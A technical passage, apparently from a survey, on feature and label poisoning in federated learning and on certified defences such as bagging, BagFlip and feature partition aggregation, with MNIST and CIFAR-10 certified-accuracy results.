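Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is limited in softmax regression with features that are never negative. The gradient for each class is the average of an error between −1 and 1 multiplied by the input. No entry of it can therefore be larger than the same entry of the client's average input. With $K$ classes, this gives

$$A \le 2\sqrt{K}\,\max_w \|\bar{x}_w\|$$

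where $\bar{x}_w$ is the average input of client $w$. Nothing in this argument requires the poisoned client's inputs to be genuine, so the bound also holds for altered features, but an attacker who changes the inputs can change the bound itself.

The size of the change depends on the feasible set. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a norm of about 9, and an all-white one has a norm of 28. A client that replaced its images with white ones could roughly triple the bound on $A$, which would raise the error bound ninefold. Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel would add no more than 0.9 to the norm, so the plain mean would keep nearly the same guarantee. For features with no natural maximum, such as the number of packets in a network connection, $A$ has no limit unless the client's software clips the values, and a malicious client that controls the software could remove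 that step.

Feature poisoning can also violate two other assumptions. The 2024 paper assumes that gradients vary no more within a poisoned client than within an honest one, because the features stay clean. The 2026 paper assumes that poisoned clients' gradients change smoothly with the parameters. In softmax regression, the curvature of the loss depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so altered inputs can break this assumption but false labels can't. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions fail under general data poisoning.

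Bounded inputs may not be enough to protect deep networks. The measurements of $A$ in neural networks covered only false labels. Bouaziz and colleagues optimised images to imitate a malicious gradient. Under plain averaging, a dose of 1 percent made training diverge, although every pixel value was valid. The case for the plain mean is therefore less plausible for optimised images in deep networks than for small edits and simple models.

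### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a particular prediction will not change if the attack is below a stated size. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds at that size.

In bagging, the simplest version, the defender trains many models, each on a small random selection of the training data, and combines their predictions by majority vote. If few samples are poisoned, most models are trained on none of them. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 96.95 percent with 50 poisoned samples in one comparison. The guarantee covers any change to a sample, including altered features, false labels or both.

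*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) randomly changes features before training. The defender trains many models, 1,000 in the experiments, each on a small set of samples in which every feature has a fixed chance of switching to another value. If an attacker has changed one pixel in an image, the random changes often produce an image that could also have come from the original. This makes the poisoned dataset statistically hard to distinguish from the clean one, which limits how far the models' vote can move. The method then calculates the worst result that any learning algorithm could give within that limit. When labels may also be false, it randomly changes them too.

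The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, in percent, against an attacker who can change one pixel in each poisoned image. Each model trained on 100 images, and in this version of *BagFlip* each pixel kept its value with probability 0.8.

| Share of training images altered | 0 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 94.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *BagFlip* | 90.7 | 73.9 | 46.2 | 33.4 | 24.2 | 5.1 |

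Bagging's guarantee disappears when more than 0.66 percent of the training images are poisoned. At about that point, half of all random selections of 100 images contain a poisoned one, so models trained only on clean images no longer form a majority. *BagFlip* keeps a guarantee beyond this point because a single changed pixel has only a limited effect, even on a model trained on the changed image.

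But when the attacker could change eight or more pixels per image, bagging did better than this version of *BagFlip*. With unlimited changes to 0.53 percent of the images, bagging certified 61.5 percent of predictions and *BagFlip* 39.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues also certify predictions against backdoors, in which the attacker also changes test inputs, but these guarantees were almost zero on CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset.

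In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features among models instead of the samples. Each model in their method, feature partition aggregation, trains on a different set of features from every sample. An altered feature can then affect at most one vote, even if the attacker changes it in all training samples and in the test input. Each vote that moves from the leading class to the runner-up reduces the margin by two, so a margin of $G$ votes withstands $\lfloor G/2 \rfloor$ altered features. If 15 of 21 models vote for one class and 6 for another, the margin is nine and the prediction withstands four altered features. Nowroozi and colleagues' random feature selection also limits which features a model uses, but it has no proof of robustness like this one.

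With more than two classes, a run-off improves the guarantee. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, in which each model votes for whichever of the two it rates higher. This raised the median guarantee from 9 to 12 pixels on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Features | Median number of altered features withstood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% |
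| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 | 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames house prices | 352 | 3 | 65.5% |

For the last two datasets, a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature or within 15 percent of the true price. Accuracy falls considerably because each model has little information and can't use interactions between features assigned to different models. The main guarantee also assumes correct labels.

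The two methods protect against different attacks. Feature partition aggregation covers an attacker who changes the same 12 pixels in every MNIST image, but it gives no useful guarantee if the attacker changes one pixel in each of 600 images and picks a different pixel almost every time. *BagFlip* covers the second attack, because 600 images are 1 percent of the training set, but not the first. Neither method gives much protection against adversarial perturbations that slightly change every pixel in a large share of the images.

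### Using certified defences in federated training

Bagging and *BagFlip* need random samples of all the data, which no single party in a federation can draw, so the server would have to rely on clients to sample correctly. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one is malicious, it holds 10 percent of the data, four times the largest share in the table above. Bagging looks more promising for phones. If 0.1 percent of the phones are malicious and all hold equal amounts of data, they would fall within bagging's guarantee for unlimited changes to 0.13 percent of the images, which has a certified accuracy of 90.8 percent on MNIST. But the federation would have to train about 1,000 models.

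Voting among groups of clients would not require random selections. If 100 clients formed 20 groups and each group trained its own model, a malicious client could change at most one vote, whatever it did to its features, labels or updates. Four malicious clients could not overturn a vote of 15 to 5. But each model would learn from only five clients, which could lower accuracy a lot when the clients' data differ.

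Feature partition aggregation fits vertical federated learning better, because each party already holds its own columns. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each sensor measures one feature, so an attacker who controls one sensor can alter every record. If each model used all of one party's columns and no others, each party could change only one vote. Each model would still need the labels for training, and no model could learn from combinations of different parties' columns.

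In horizontal federated learning, the clients could train a separate shared model for each set of features. This would protect against a compromised component that affects the same few columns on many clients, such as a faulty speed sensor in one make of car. It wouldn't stop a client that can edit all its columns, because that client could poison every model. On CIFAR-10, each client would also have to train 115 small models to obtain the guarantee in the table. But the vote takes place after training and doesn't require access to individual updates, so this defence would work with secure aggregation, unlike Multi-Krum or FLTrust in their ordinary form.
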